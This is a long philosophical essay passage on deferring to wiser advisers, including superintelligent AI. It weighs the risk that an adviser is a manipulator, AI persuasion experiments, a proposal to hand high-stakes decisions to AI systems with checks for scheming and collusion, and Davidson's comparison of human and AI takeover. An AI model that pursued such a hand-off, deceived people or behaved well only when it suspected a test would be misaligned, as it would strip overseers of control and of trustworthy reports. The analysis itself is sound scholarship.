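Enoch agreed that deference is fishy, and suggested that this is because moral emotions usually attach to particular good and bad things. We hope that a man visits his sick friend because he cares about the friend, not because he wants to do whatever morality requires. Those who defer show this second kind of concern, for the good *de dicto*, which can look cold. But the argument for good outcomes depends on the ruler having this motive, so its defenders have little reason to find it distasteful.

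Suppose a hospital director often has to decide which of two patients gets the last bed in intensive care. She judges correctly 70% of the time, and an adviser does so 90% of the time. Over 100 decisions, she will wrong about 30 patients if she relies on herself and about 10 if she defers. It would be hard to justify wronging about 20 more patients because she wanted to understand the reasons for her decisions.

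The adviser might not be honest, however. Suppose that with probability q he is manipulative, and then he gives the right answer only 20% of the time. If she defers, her chance of deciding correctly is

0.9(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.9 − 0.7q.

Deferring is better than relying on her own judgement, which is right 70% of the time, only if q, the probability that the adviser is a manipulator, is below 2/7, or about 0.29. If q is 0.25, she should defer, and she would be right 72.5% of the time. The threshold would rise to about 0.57 if her own judgement were right only half the time, and fall to about 0.07 if it were right 85% of the time. People with poor judgement have the most to gain from advice, but they may also be the worst at estimating q.

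The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, and a manipulator's mistakes probably aren't. Suppose that an honest mistake costs 1 and a mistake that a manipulator induces costs 5. Relying on herself then costs the director 0.3 per decision on average. Deferring costs

0.1(1 − q) + (0.8 × 5)q = 0.1 + 3.9q,

so she should defer only if q is below about 0.05. If the manipulator's mistakes cost a thousand times as much, which is conceivable when the decision is whether to give him control of an army, q has to be below about 1 in 4,000. Enoch's argument is strong for hospital beds, but the same duty to minimise risk can forbid deference when the stakes are high and the adviser's motives are uncertain.

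### Recognising someone wiser

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could choose between two people who both claim to be experts. She can compare their arguments, check their credentials, past predictions and possible biases, and find out whether other experts agree with them.

In many fields, the best evidence of an adviser's expertise is a record of correct predictions. In Goldman's example, a novice can't follow an astronomer's calculations, but she can see whether a solar eclipse happens on the predicted day. Claims about values can't be checked this way. If a doctor predicts that a patient will walk by June, you can wait until June and see, but waiting won't show you whether he is right that a short, happy life is better than a long, dull one. To check his record on such questions, it seems that you already need to know the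 answers, in which case you don't need his advice.

Howell thought people exaggerate this difficulty. Someone who is a good judge of honesty might confirm that an adviser is too, and then trust him about something she knows less well, such as justice between generations. She can also rely on what others say about him, as most of us do with scientists. These are fair replies, but most of the moral questions that people can answer confidently are ones that any decent adviser would get right and a dishonest one would know how to answer.

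The hospital director does have one rough test, because her own judgement is better than chance. If her mistakes and the adviser's are independent, an honest adviser will disagree with her about 34% of the time, and a manipulative one about 62% of the time. Over 50 decisions, that is roughly 17 disagreements against 31, which is enough to tell them apart. But the test can mislead her early on. Suppose she starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that he is manipulative. After a single disagreement she should raise this to

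(0.2 × 0.62) / (0.2 × 0.62 + 0.8 × 0.34) ≈ 0.31,

which is already too high for her to defer to him on the next case. If she dismisses him then, she loses whatever an honest adviser could have taught her, since he could only have corrected her by disagreeing.

The test also ranks advisers in the wrong order for people whose values are bad. If a Roman slave-owner is right about the treatment of slaves only 30% of the time, the honest adviser will disagree with him in 66% of cases and the manipulative one in 38%, so he will conclude that the manipulator is wiser. A patient manipulator can also pass the test with anyone by giving good advice until the decision he cares about comes up.

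Arguments are easier to check than to invent, so a student can follow a proof she could never have found. Being able to check an argument helps less when it rests on premises about what matters. In Korsgaard's story, the honest lawyer reasoned plausibly to the conclusion that her honesty had no good basis. In Howell's paper, Sam has written two excellent doctoral dissertations, one defending utilitarianism and the other attacking the whole family of theories it belongs to. Rigorous examiners passed both and suggested that he publish them. At least one of the dissertations has a false conclusion, and the examiners, presumably very good at checking arguments, did not find the error. Sam has no idea which one is right and asks the app.

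Agreement between advisers can be strong evidence if they reached their views independently. If two advisers who are each right 90% of the time independently give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, that answer is correct with a probability of almost 99%. If one is copying the other, the probability stays at 90%. Goldman made this point about a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that even a thousand followers agreeing with him adds no evidence that he is right. AI systems that learn from much the same human writing may be closer to the guru's followers than to independent witnesses. People who grew up with the same final values will also agree about them whether or not those values are right. And if everyone defers to whoever seems wisest, they will soon all agree, but their agreement will no longer be evidence that they are right.

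### Why being convinced is poor evidence

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that we can skip these tests, as many people would, and trust a wise adviser to convince us. It reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people whom the persuaders tried to convince. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

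The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They shifted people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

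The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made an AI system write at human length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the system did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. The number of *accurate* claims predicted persuasion less well.

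People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with feeling that one had learned a lot. So feeling convinced and better informed after a conversation is very weak evidence that the other person is wise.

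These were opinions about policy, and the participants were paid to chat with a stranger, typically for 14 minutes. A ruler with years to compare his advisers might do better. But people who miss false claims about facts seem unlikely to be good at spotting bad arguments about what to value, where they can't look anything up.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Someone who waits a year before acting on advice will probably escape most of this kind of influence, but the effect of a good argument might fade too. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, the computer engineer Wei Dai is more pessimistic. He thinks that defending people against manipulation by AI systems may require solving metaphilosophy (the question of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it reliable), and that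 this may take at least several decades.

### Advisers far beyond human ability

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed a principle of epistemic deference. A superintelligent system would be more likely than we are to have true beliefs about most topics, so we should defer to its opinion whenever we can. He used the principle to argue against giving such a system a fixed list of values, because its designers would probably get the list wrong and it could be better to have the system work out what they should have wanted.

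The principle is hard to dispute for questions such as whether a bridge will hold, but it has two gaps when applied to values. First, Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis allows for a system that plans superbly but lacks whatever faculty people use to grasp moral facts. Second, the principle concerns what the system believes, but people only have access to what it tells them. A system that knew what was good but didn't care about it could lie to them.

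In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer raised a different difficulty, which would arise even with a perfectly obedient system. He imagined humans who serve the interests of ants, as the ants understand those interests. In one version, the humans may only give the ants information. They can tell the ants where to find food but can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus wipes out many colonies. In another, the humans may act directly, but only in ways that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the others but aren't allowed to use an antifungal, and the fungus again wipes out many colonies.

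Giving the humans more freedom doesn't reliably help. In a third version, they feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The ants have no concept of an anteater farm and can't object to it. Conitzer doubts that any arrangement is completely satisfactory. If he is right, people who follow Hills's ideal of understanding and act only on reasons they can follow will reject some of a superintelligent adviser's most valuable advice. They will also avoid some harms they have no concept of. The analogy may exaggerate the gap between people and such an adviser, though. Unlike ants, people have a language in which they can learn new concepts, and most of them came to accept that germs exist without ever seeing one.

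Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu's *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018) proposes a more modest adviser, an AI system that asks users for their moral principles, gathers the relevant facts and tells them which option best fits those principles. A shopper who cares about animal welfare and workers' pay could ask it which coffee to buy, and it would be quicker, better informed and more consistent than she is. She would be letting it weigh her own values for her, which is the kind of deference that Howell found only somewhat troubling. But the system can't do much for people whose principles are bad, because it would advise a user who cares only about his own family on how best to favour them.

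Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected that such a system leaves its users too little to do. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), they proposed an assistant that mostly asks questions. It would ask the shopper what she means by fair pay, point out that she seems to apply the idea to coffee but not to clothes, and supply facts she had missed. She would have to reach the answer herself, which would probably build the abilities that Hills listed. The questions could also change someone's principles, because a user who has to defend caring only about his family may find that he can't.

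Both designs are useful. A hospital director with ten minutes to decide while two patients wait needs a verdict and has no time for a Socratic dialogue. A ruler choosing values for the coming centuries has time for the questions and needs to be able to apply the answers. But questioning doesn't protect against manipulation. Armstrong's agent could rig its own moral education by inviting leading questions, and an assistant could just as easily ask them uninvited. The AI systems in the persuasion experiments mostly supplied information, so the experiments don't measure how far a system could steer people by questioning them.

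### Handing over the decisions

Someone who trusted a wiser adviser completely could let the adviser make the decisions. The blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argued in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for Forethought, that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, including decisions about what to value. He does not want a sudden handover and thinks the change could come gradually, for example by giving political rights to digital minds, which might then come to outnumber human voters.

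He gives three reasons to prefer AI rulers. They could be more virtuous than people, because their makers can aim at virtue, whereas people evolved without any such aim. They could be much better at hard decisions, such as how to divide up the resources of space without a wasteful race for them. And they could decide quickly enough to keep up with very fast technological change. He adds that today's AI models are already nicer and more reflective than people. This is weak evidence that AI rulers would be more virtuous, since developers train models to sound nice and reflective, but the other two reasons don't depend on it.

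Bentham's Bulldog also wants these AI systems to revise their values, not just apply ours. Much of his case rests on how bad a moral mistake could be. In population ethics, totalists want the greatest total welfare. Critical-level theorists think that adding a person makes the world better only if her welfare is above a certain level. Suppose that level is 10 and someone creates a trillion people with a welfare of 5 each. Totalists count this as a gain of 5 trillion, while critical-level theorists count it as a loss of 5 trillion. He doubts that people will ever settle such questions by themselves. He guesses that a future built on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best one, and that a future without any moral guidance would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise.

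He objects to keeping people in charge with AI systems as their advisers, partly because he expects people to ignore advice they don't like, such as advice to take the suffering of wild animals seriously. He also compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison works if the adviser is honest, because the beginner will mostly veto good moves. But a veto is mainly useful against a dishonest adviser, and people who can't improve on an adviser's judgment can still notice when the adviser is stealing from them.

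#### Disenfranchised humans

The proposal would leave most humans without a say in the biggest decisions. Bentham's Bulldog replies that without a hand-off, far more beings may lose out, because nearly all future minds could be digital and humans might give them no rights. Humans could also keep the solar system and run it as they liked, while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the universe. He also suspects democracy is valuable mainly because it leads to good decisions. We already elect representatives to decide for us, and few people object that children can't vote.

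However, voters can dismiss their representatives, and children grow up to make their own decisions. The appeal to digital minds is stronger, but it assumes that they will be conscious and that the AI rulers will look after them. Giving digital minds the vote would also create a new danger, because anyone who could copy them easily could create large numbers of voters.

Finally, he argues that the benefits to digital minds would outweigh any harm to humans. Citing Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans, he calculates that a hand-off would benefit at least billions of beings for every human who lost a vote. But if the new rulers turned out badly, those same billions would suffer, so the larger population gives people no reason to accept a higher risk of manipulation.

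#### Alien values

Another objection is that the AI systems might discover what is good and we might hate it. An environmentalist, for example, may care about forests and not about whatever turns out to matter more. Bentham's Bulldog answers that our values will change anyway. Over a very long time, he argues, either someone locks in today's values or they drift. Lock-in would be as frightening as if the ancient Egyptians had locked in their values, and without guidance, values will drift towards whatever spreads most easily. He would rather have our values follow good reasoning.

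He also argues that people already have reason to want what they would want if they were wiser. Someone about to drink from a glass has a reason not to if the drink is poisoned, whether or not she knows it. It is less clear that this extends to final values. The drinker already wants to stay alive, and avoiding the poison serves that wish. An environmentalist who learns that her wiser self would replace the forests with something else may have no present wish that replacing them would serve.

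If there are no moral truths, his AI systems would look for a compromise between the values that people would hold after reflection. He thinks that few people both believe in moral truths and don't care about following them, so few should worry that those truths might be strange. That may be true of philosophers, who have usually thought about the question, but most people have never had to choose between a moral truth and something they love.

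### Could people check the preconditions?

Bentham's Bulldog would not hand anything important to the AI systems of today. He sets six conditions:

1. There is strong evidence that the AI systems are not secretly scheming.
2. They are good at philosophy and really want to find the moral truth.
3. They are willing to go on changing their values, and don't want to lock any in without a very strong reason.
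4. Their preferences are coherent and change only for good reasons.
5. They are intelligent enough for the decisions they would make.
6. They have done well with lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company.

People could check some of these reasonably well. They can measure intelligence on problems with known answers, and see from a company's accounts whether an AI system ruined it. They can test coherence by giving a system the same dilemma in different words, months apart. But a ruthless system could pass all three tests. Frankfurt's willing addict has perfectly coherent preferences, and many profitable companies have had unethical owners.

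The condition about scheming is harder. He suggests checking whether the systems stay friendly in important situations where they could misbehave, or examining their inner workings to find out what motivates them. Good behavior in a test is reassuring only if the system doesn't suspect it is being tested, and nobody can observe how it behaves with real power before the hand-off. Examining its inner workings would avoid this problem if the methods were good enough. He is confident that in 500 years we will either know whether we have solved the problem or be dead, but people need to know before they hand over power.

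The hardest condition to check is skill at philosophy. He suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AI systems are better at it than the best humans. The example of Sam's examiners shows how that could go wrong. In a follow-up essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning and help to train some that are slightly better than themselves. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. He argues that good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce, so each generation could judge the one after it.

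The proposal works only if every generation chooses its successors well. If each generation has a 95% chance of picking successors who are wiser, and not just more impressive, the chance that ten generations all succeed is about 60%. According to Forethought's summary of a podcast about the proposal, the interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, also doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. The conversation also covered the opposite danger, that judges who reject any conclusion that seems weird to humans could train the systems to stop at something mediocre.

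The follow-up essay also describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman that relies less on judges. Developers would train several superintelligent systems that reason differently, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would test the systems in mathematics, science and forecasting, where people can check the answers, and then ask the best performers the philosophical questions. This would weed out bad reasoners but might not find good values, because two systems could be equally good at forecasting and start from different intuitions about suffering. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this might happen, but hopes that very different approaches will converge. If they don't, people would know not to trust any of them too far. Overall, he thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that answer the important moral questions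 correctly.

An AI system's willingness to change its mind is hard to interpret, even though it is easy to observe. A system that changes its mind after every clever argument fails the test of coherence, while one that never does may already have locked in its values. To know whether a system changed its mind for good reasons, people would again have to judge the philosophical arguments.

He suggests two ways to manage some of this uncertainty. If the hand-off comes early, there should be a legal procedure for taking power back, something like a constitutional convention. He would also have governments require leading AI systems from different companies to agree on a plan before it goes ahead, with investigators checking for collusion. Both would help against honest mistakes that people can recognise afterwards. They are weaker against a manipulator, because a legal procedure only works on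 rulers who obey the law. The humans at the convention would also have to decide whether things had gone wrong, and they would probably hear most of the evidence from the AI systems whose powers they were debating.

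## Would powerful people with wise advisers choose to reflect?

An honest adviser far wiser than any human can improve a ruler only if the ruler asks him open-ended moral questions, such as whether the ruler's aims are worth pursuing at all. The ruler must also believe the answers and act on them, even if that means giving up something he loves.

Suppose a ruler wants to cover the nearby planets with monuments to his dynasty. If he only asks how to build them faster, he will get good engineering advice but may never consider whether to build them. If he does ask whether to build them, and hears that the same resources could support billions of happy lives, he may decide that the adviser undervalues greatness. Or he may accept the point and order the monuments anyway. A more persuasive adviser might convince a ruler who disagrees, but can do little to change one who never asks or doesn't care.

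### Why secure power might make people better

The case for optimism starts from the fact that most people wish others more good than harm. People are often selfish, but few would refuse to relieve a stranger's agony if they could do it without sacrificing anything. A ruler with superintelligent AI systems would have to sacrifice almost nothing to help his subjects. He could make them all rich with one instruction and never notice the expense.

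Such a ruler, who would need nobody's labour and fear no revolt, would also lack the motives behind much of the cruelty in history. The agents of King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised people in the Congo to get rubber. Russian nobles who freed their serfs would have lost much of their income. Many tyrants terrorised their subjects because a successful revolt could mean death for the tyrant and his family.

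Rulers have also done enormous harm through ignorance, often because their subordinates were afraid to tell them the truth. A Soviet party chief in Ryazan promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple the region's meat production. To keep the promise, he had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production in the following years. An honest and competent adviser would have told Khrushchev that the plan was absurd.

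A secure ruler will also hear his critics call him a tyrant, and he will probably wonder eventually whether they have a point. If he would rather hear flattery than an honest answer, he will have to order his advisers to flatter him, and that is harder to forget than ordinary self-deception. And if he can become a great hero as easily as a great villain, he will probably prefer to be a hero.

Optimists usually make an exception for sadists, who would only become better at causing the suffering they enjoy. The optimists' claim is about most people, including most of those likely to hold power.

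Pessimists note that Leopold treated the Belgians far better than the Congolese, which suggests that he behaved worst where he had the most power. But he also had more to gain from abusing the Congolese, so we can't tell from his case which explanation is right. The treatment of Native Americans is more worrying for the optimist. Settlers had little reason to keep Native Americans alive, because they wanted their land and had little need of their labour. A ruler with galaxies to spare wouldn't need his subjects' land, but he wouldn't need his subjects either, and he might prefer to create new ones he liked better.

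Even a benevolent ruler could be dangerous. He might try to "cure" gay people, or turn everyone into his ideology's model citizen, and sincerely believe he was helping them. Open-ended advice could correct him, but if he is sure he is doing good, he has little reason to ask for it.

It is also unclear whether safety makes people reflective. Many people in rich countries are safe from violence and hunger but still worry about status and what others think of them. A ruler could relieve that worry by having his AI systems make everyone admire him. People often rethink their lives after an illness or a divorce, but he could avoid or quickly forget most such misfortunes. A three-year-old who got whatever he asked for probably wouldn't grow into a wise adult, because he would rarely ask for the frustrations that help children grow up. An adult ruler starts with more sense, but he might not ask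 for frustrations either.

The optimist can answer that the ruler only has to ask once. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that he sincerely asks whether his values are mistaken. Over 300 years, the chance that he asks at least once is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

But he might first do something that prevents him from ever asking, such as replacing his adviser with a flatterer or altering his own mind to remove all doubt. If p is the yearly chance that he asks and q is the yearly chance that he closes his mind in this way, and he never does both in the same year, the chance that he eventually asks before closing his mind is

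p / (p + q).

With p at 1% and q at 3%, the chance is only 25%, even if the ruler lives forever. So the optimist has to show that people are much more likely to seek moral advice than to shut it out, and can't rely on the ruler having plenty of time.

### Choosing advisers who agree

Forethought gives a reason to think that powerful people will avoid moral reflection. Today's politicians choose advisers who broadly share their worldview, and they ask those advisers how to carry it out, not whether it is fundamentally wrong. A ruler choosing between AI systems could be even more selective, because he could have one made with exactly the opinions he likes.

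The comparison with politicians may be a little unfair. Politicians hire allies partly because they need loyalty, whereas a ruler whose power was secure could tolerate a critic. He might also struggle to find a useful adviser who flattered him. An AI system that can invent new technology has to be good at distinguishing truth from wishful thinking, so it probably wouldn't flatter him by accident. But it could still withhold the truth if he wanted that.

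An adviser can also be completely honest while answering only the question he is asked. If the ruler asks how to be happy, the adviser might truthfully tell him to take up sailing, or to join a religion that suits his temperament, without mentioning his subjects.

Other rulers might ask moral questions but restrict the answers. Forethought expects that some people will accept only reflection that can't depart from a favourite starting point, such as environmentalism, a particular religion or an overwhelming concern for biological humans. An environmentalist ruler might ask which forests to restore first but forbid any suggestion that forests matter less than he thinks. He could learn a lot about forests without ever questioning his final values.

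Suppose a ruler does ask without restrictions. His AI systems could run billions of simulations in which he reflects for millions of years, and report what he came to believe. Forethought suspects that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on the good *de dicto* confusing or senseless, assume that their views wouldn't change much, or see their reflective self as an alien creature they didn't want to become. If the ruler sees his reflective self that way, he will read the report as a stranger's opinions and have little reason to adopt them.

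The adviser could explain the arguments instead. But an argument that would convince the ruler after a million years, with a much better brain, may not convince him now. Forethought compares the task to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. A patient teacher might manage that in a few years if the priest were eager to learn. The ruler has more time than that, so lack of interest is probably a bigger obstacle for him than lack of understanding.

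He might also believe the advice but not follow it. In another of Forethought's examples, you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but you strongly suspect that after countless years of reflection you could no longer justify caring more about your partner than about anyone else. You would probably buy the present anyway. Most of us would think well of you for it, so refusing to follow your reflective self isn't always a vice. But a ruler can refuse for worse reasons. If he wants only what is best for himself, he can agree with his adviser about what would be best overall and still ignore the advice, unless internalists are right that moral belief necessarily motivates people.

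Forethought does allow that, on strong forms of moral realism, people who reflect might come to want to promote the good even if they didn't want to at first. A ruler who took up ethics out of boredom could then end up caring about the good, though this wouldn't help with rulers who never start reflecting.

### Would extreme wealth make people generous?

A ruler who never reflects might still spend most of his wealth on other people, simply because he runs out of things to buy for himself. A second yacht is less exciting than the first, and a twentieth is a nuisance. Helping a second million people, on the other hand, does about as much good as helping the first million. Forethought represents someone with both kinds of want by the utility function

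U(x, y) = f(x) + y,

where x is what he spends on himself and y is what he spends on others. The function f is strictly concave, which means that each extra dollar he spends on himself adds less than the one before.

For example, let f(x) be 1,000 times the natural logarithm of x, with x and y in millions of dollars. An extra million spent on himself adds about 1,000/x to his utility, and an extra million spent on others always adds 1. He therefore does best to spend his first $1 billion on himself and everything beyond that on others. With $2 billion he gives away half of his money, and with $1 trillion he gives away 99.9%, although his values are the same throughout.

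Forethought thinks abundance will probably increase the share of resources that people spend altruistically. But money fails to satisfy some other wants too. Someone might want to collect galaxies, see more and more shrines to himself, or own more galaxy-sized artworks than his rival. He might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years. Ideological goals can be just as hard to satisfy.

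Suppose the person in the example also likes monuments, and an extra million spent on them always adds 1.1 to his utility. He now spends about $909 million on himself and everything else on monuments. Other people get nothing, however rich he becomes, even though he cares about them almost as much as he cares about monuments. In this model, once he is rich enough, all further money goes to his strongest insatiable want, even if it is only slightly stronger than the next. Real people usually spread their spending more widely, because their interest in things like monuments also fades as they spend more on them.

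#### What billionaires give

Billionaires give away a small part of their income, which is some evidence that wealth doesn't make people generous. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At an assumed return of 5% a year after inflation, they could spend $800 billion a year without touching their capital. They give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of that income. Forethought also notes that people's wealth today correlates very little with the share of their spending that goes to charity, and that the correlation may even be negative within rich countries.

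The $50 billion figure is rough. People with more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth. If billionaires gave in proportion to their wealth, they gave between $40 billion and $50 billion. Because this assumes that billionaires give the same share of their wealth as people with $50 million, we can't use it to tell whether people in this group become more or less generous as they get richer, which is what the abundance argument is about.

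The 6% also depends on what we divide by. With a return of 3%, it would be about 10%. Billionaires look much more generous if we divide by what they actually spend, because they probably reinvest most of their returns. Forethought guesses that giving makes up between 20% and 50% of their spending. It matters whether they are saving to give later or because they enjoy owning companies, but one year's figures don't show which. The figures also don't measure how much good the money does, since a donation to a billionaire's old university counts the same as one that pays for malaria nets.

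The figures also don't refute the abundance argument for someone far richer than any billionaire. If the person in the example needed $1 trillion before he began to give, he would look completely selfish with $100 billion but would give away almost all of $1 quadrillion. Forethought treats the figures as only weak evidence, which seems right. But they do count against the idea that people become generous as soon as they have more than they could ever need.

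Even a ruler who spent only 1% of a galaxy's resources on his subjects could give them all lives of luxury. Many people would be satisfied with that, though by Forethought's high standard he might still be wasting nearly everything.

### Who seizes power?

So far the ruler has been more or less an ordinary person with extraordinary resources, but someone who takes over the world is unlikely to be ordinary. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note for Forethought, Davidson (2025) argued that we should think about the sort of person who would do it. People vary enormously in how kind they are, and he expects those willing to seize power for themselves to be more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy).

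Even a modest tendency of this kind could matter a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of people have strong dark-triad traits and that each of them is ten times as likely as anyone else to end up as ruler. The chance that the ruler has these traits is then

(0.02 × 10) / (0.02 × 10 + 0.98) ≈ 0.17.

If they are fifty times as likely, it is about one half. Nobody knows the true ratio, and it probably depends on how the ruler gains power. Winning a coup takes different traits from founding a company that happens to build the most powerful AI system, and some people gain power because others trust them.

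These traits could block reflection at every step. A narcissist may never suspect that his values need correcting. A Machiavellian will ask for plenty of advice, but mostly about handling his rivals. A psychopath could follow a moral argument and still not care about its conclusion.

Davidson also suggested that a world leader with dark-triad traits might behave better once his power was secure. People with these traits often behave badly because it gets them something, and a leader with advanced technology would have less to gain from mistreating anyone. This is the optimist's argument again, but it is weaker for people who hurt others out of sadism or revenge, since abundance doesn't remove those motives.

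Davidson also noted that whether someone seizes power depends more on his respect for law, property and other people's freedom than on his long-term goals. So a usurper could have fairly good aims. For example, he might believe that a much worse person will take over if he doesn't. He might listen to moral advice, but he has already shown that he will break important rules when convinced he is right.

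Davidson's main question was whether a takeover by a human would be worse than one by an AI system. He leaned towards thinking a human takeover would be worse, partly because developers can train AI systems to be kind and are less likely to make them sadistic or vengeful. He acknowledged that this was uncertain, because if an AI system seized power, at least some of its training would have failed.

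### Does power change people or reveal them?

If power mostly reveals what people are already like, we could avoid the worst outcomes by keeping bad people away from it. But if power makes decent people worse, choosing a decent ruler isn't enough. It's hard to tell which is true by watching politicians, because corrupt people may be more likely to seek office. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning power at random.

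In the first study of *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly made 162 of them leaders, who decided how much real money they and their anonymous followers in the same room would earn. A leader could keep the standard division, give up a little to help the followers, or take an extra 50 points, which cost the followers 60. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gave them 150 points and cost the followers 180.

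Leaders with one follower and three options had a 39% probability of making a selfish choice. Adding two followers raised this to 61%, and adding a fourth option instead raised it to 59%. Adding both raised it to 78%.

The second study tested whether people would break a rule they had just endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, the participants said what a responsible leader should choose. Only about 3% picked the selfish option, and the researchers announced this result to everyone. They then appointed 168 leaders, who each made five decisions in each of three stages. After the first stage, 72 randomly chosen leaders got two more followers, and after the second, they could also choose the very selfish option.

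Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 47% of those with little power never made a selfish choice in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with more power. These leaders knew what was right, because they had stated the standard themselves, but most of them broke it for money. This weakens the case that a ruler who believes good advice will follow it.

It is less clear that the leaders' characters changed. A leader who turns down 50 points and later takes 150 may already have had the same values and received a better offer. Having more followers also spread the harm. In the second study, the ordinary selfish choice took 60 points from a single follower but only 20 from each of three, which may have made it easier to excuse. More than half of the leaders with little power also broke their own standard.

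*Out of Control!?*, an article on self-control and prosocial behavior, describes research suggesting that power amplifies the dispositions people already have. In one experiment it cites, people who felt powerful behaved more antisocially when focused on their personal self than when focused on their social self. If so, power should have increased selfishness less among the honest leaders in the Swiss study. Bendahan and colleagues predicted this but didn't find it. Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start, but the test didn't predict who would resist the effect of power. But with only 72 powerful leaders, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

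Bendahan and colleagues found a larger effect of power in leaders with high testosterone. Mead et al. (2018) proposed that narcissism, especially a sense of entitlement, might explain this difference. That would fit Davidson's worry about narcissists, but the testosterone result comes from one sample of students and needs repeating before anyone relies on it. No other team seems to have repeated either of the Swiss studies exactly.

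Much of the other evidence is weaker, because many experiments only ask people to remember or imagine having power. One such study found that feeling powerful made people much better at golf and darts. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* repeated the work and concluded that power may have little or no effect on such skills. These skills aren't moral ones, but the result is a reason to be careful with surprising findings from similar methods. *When those who know do share* found no clear evidence that power makes people keep useful information to themselves. Only its first experiment, which was small, gave any support for that effect.

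An optimist can fairly object that the Swiss leaders all earned more by being selfish, whereas a ruler who already has everything would gain very little. But those leaders were also unusually safe, because they were anonymous, they had no rivals, and their followers could neither remove them nor retaliate. Most of the powerful ones still broke their own rule.

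## Does ideal reflection settle what a person should value?

Even if the ruler reflects sincerely and for as long as he needs, his values might not improve. A realist can judge the new values by the moral truth, but a subjectivist has to say that they are better because the ruler reached them in the right way, so her case depends on what the right way to reflect is.

Philosophers have tried to describe ideal reflection since at least the nineteenth century. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) traces the project to John Stuart Mill. By Mill's test, one thing adds more to your well-being than another if you would prefer it, moral considerations aside, when fully acquainted with both.

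### Four idealised judges

Roderick Firth proposed in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Such an observer knows all the non-moral facts and can picture them all vividly at once. He is consistent, has no personal stake in the matter and no special feelings for anyone involved, and is otherwise a normal human being. He is not an improved version of any particular person, and his reactions determine what is right for everybody. All ideal observers must agree, so if one would approve of a mercy killing and another would condemn it, the killing is neither right nor wrong.

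In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt imagined an actual person going through what he called cognitive psychotherapy. She thinks about the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly, at moments when they could affect her desires, and nobody uses praise, rewards or moral language to influence her. On his view, the desires that would survive this process are rational, and they determine what is good for her. A man who has avoided dogs since one bit him might lose his aversion by dwelling on how gentle most dogs are. But if his childhood had left him with an aversion that no fact could remove, Brandt's test would have to count it as rational.

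In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton argued that what is good for a person is what an improved version of her would want her actual self to want. This improved self is fully and vividly informed about herself and her situation, and makes no errors in reasoning. Railton asked what she would want for her actual self, rather than for herself, because the two have different needs. For example, a fully informed hiker has no use for a map but would want her ignorant self to carry one. In another paper, Railton described Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated. His improved self would want him to drink clear fluids instead.

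David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) idealises a group, "we", meaning the speaker and people like him. Something is a value if we would be disposed to value it when we imagined it as fully as possible. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, which is a second-order desire in Frankfurt's sense. Sobel notes that Lewis required only that we be able to imagine accurately, not that we have every true belief. For example, someone wondering whether a sailor's life is worth living has to imagine the storms and the boredom, but she doesn't need to know the chemistry of seawater.

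### What idealising seems to correct

Brandt's and Railton's theories are versions of idealising subjectivism. On this view, something is intrinsically valuable for an agent if and only if, *and because*, she would have certain attitudes towards it, such as wanting or endorsing it, after some idealising procedure. The word "because" makes the view subjectivist. A realist might agree that a perfectly informed person would value friendship, but would say that she values it because she can see that it is valuable.

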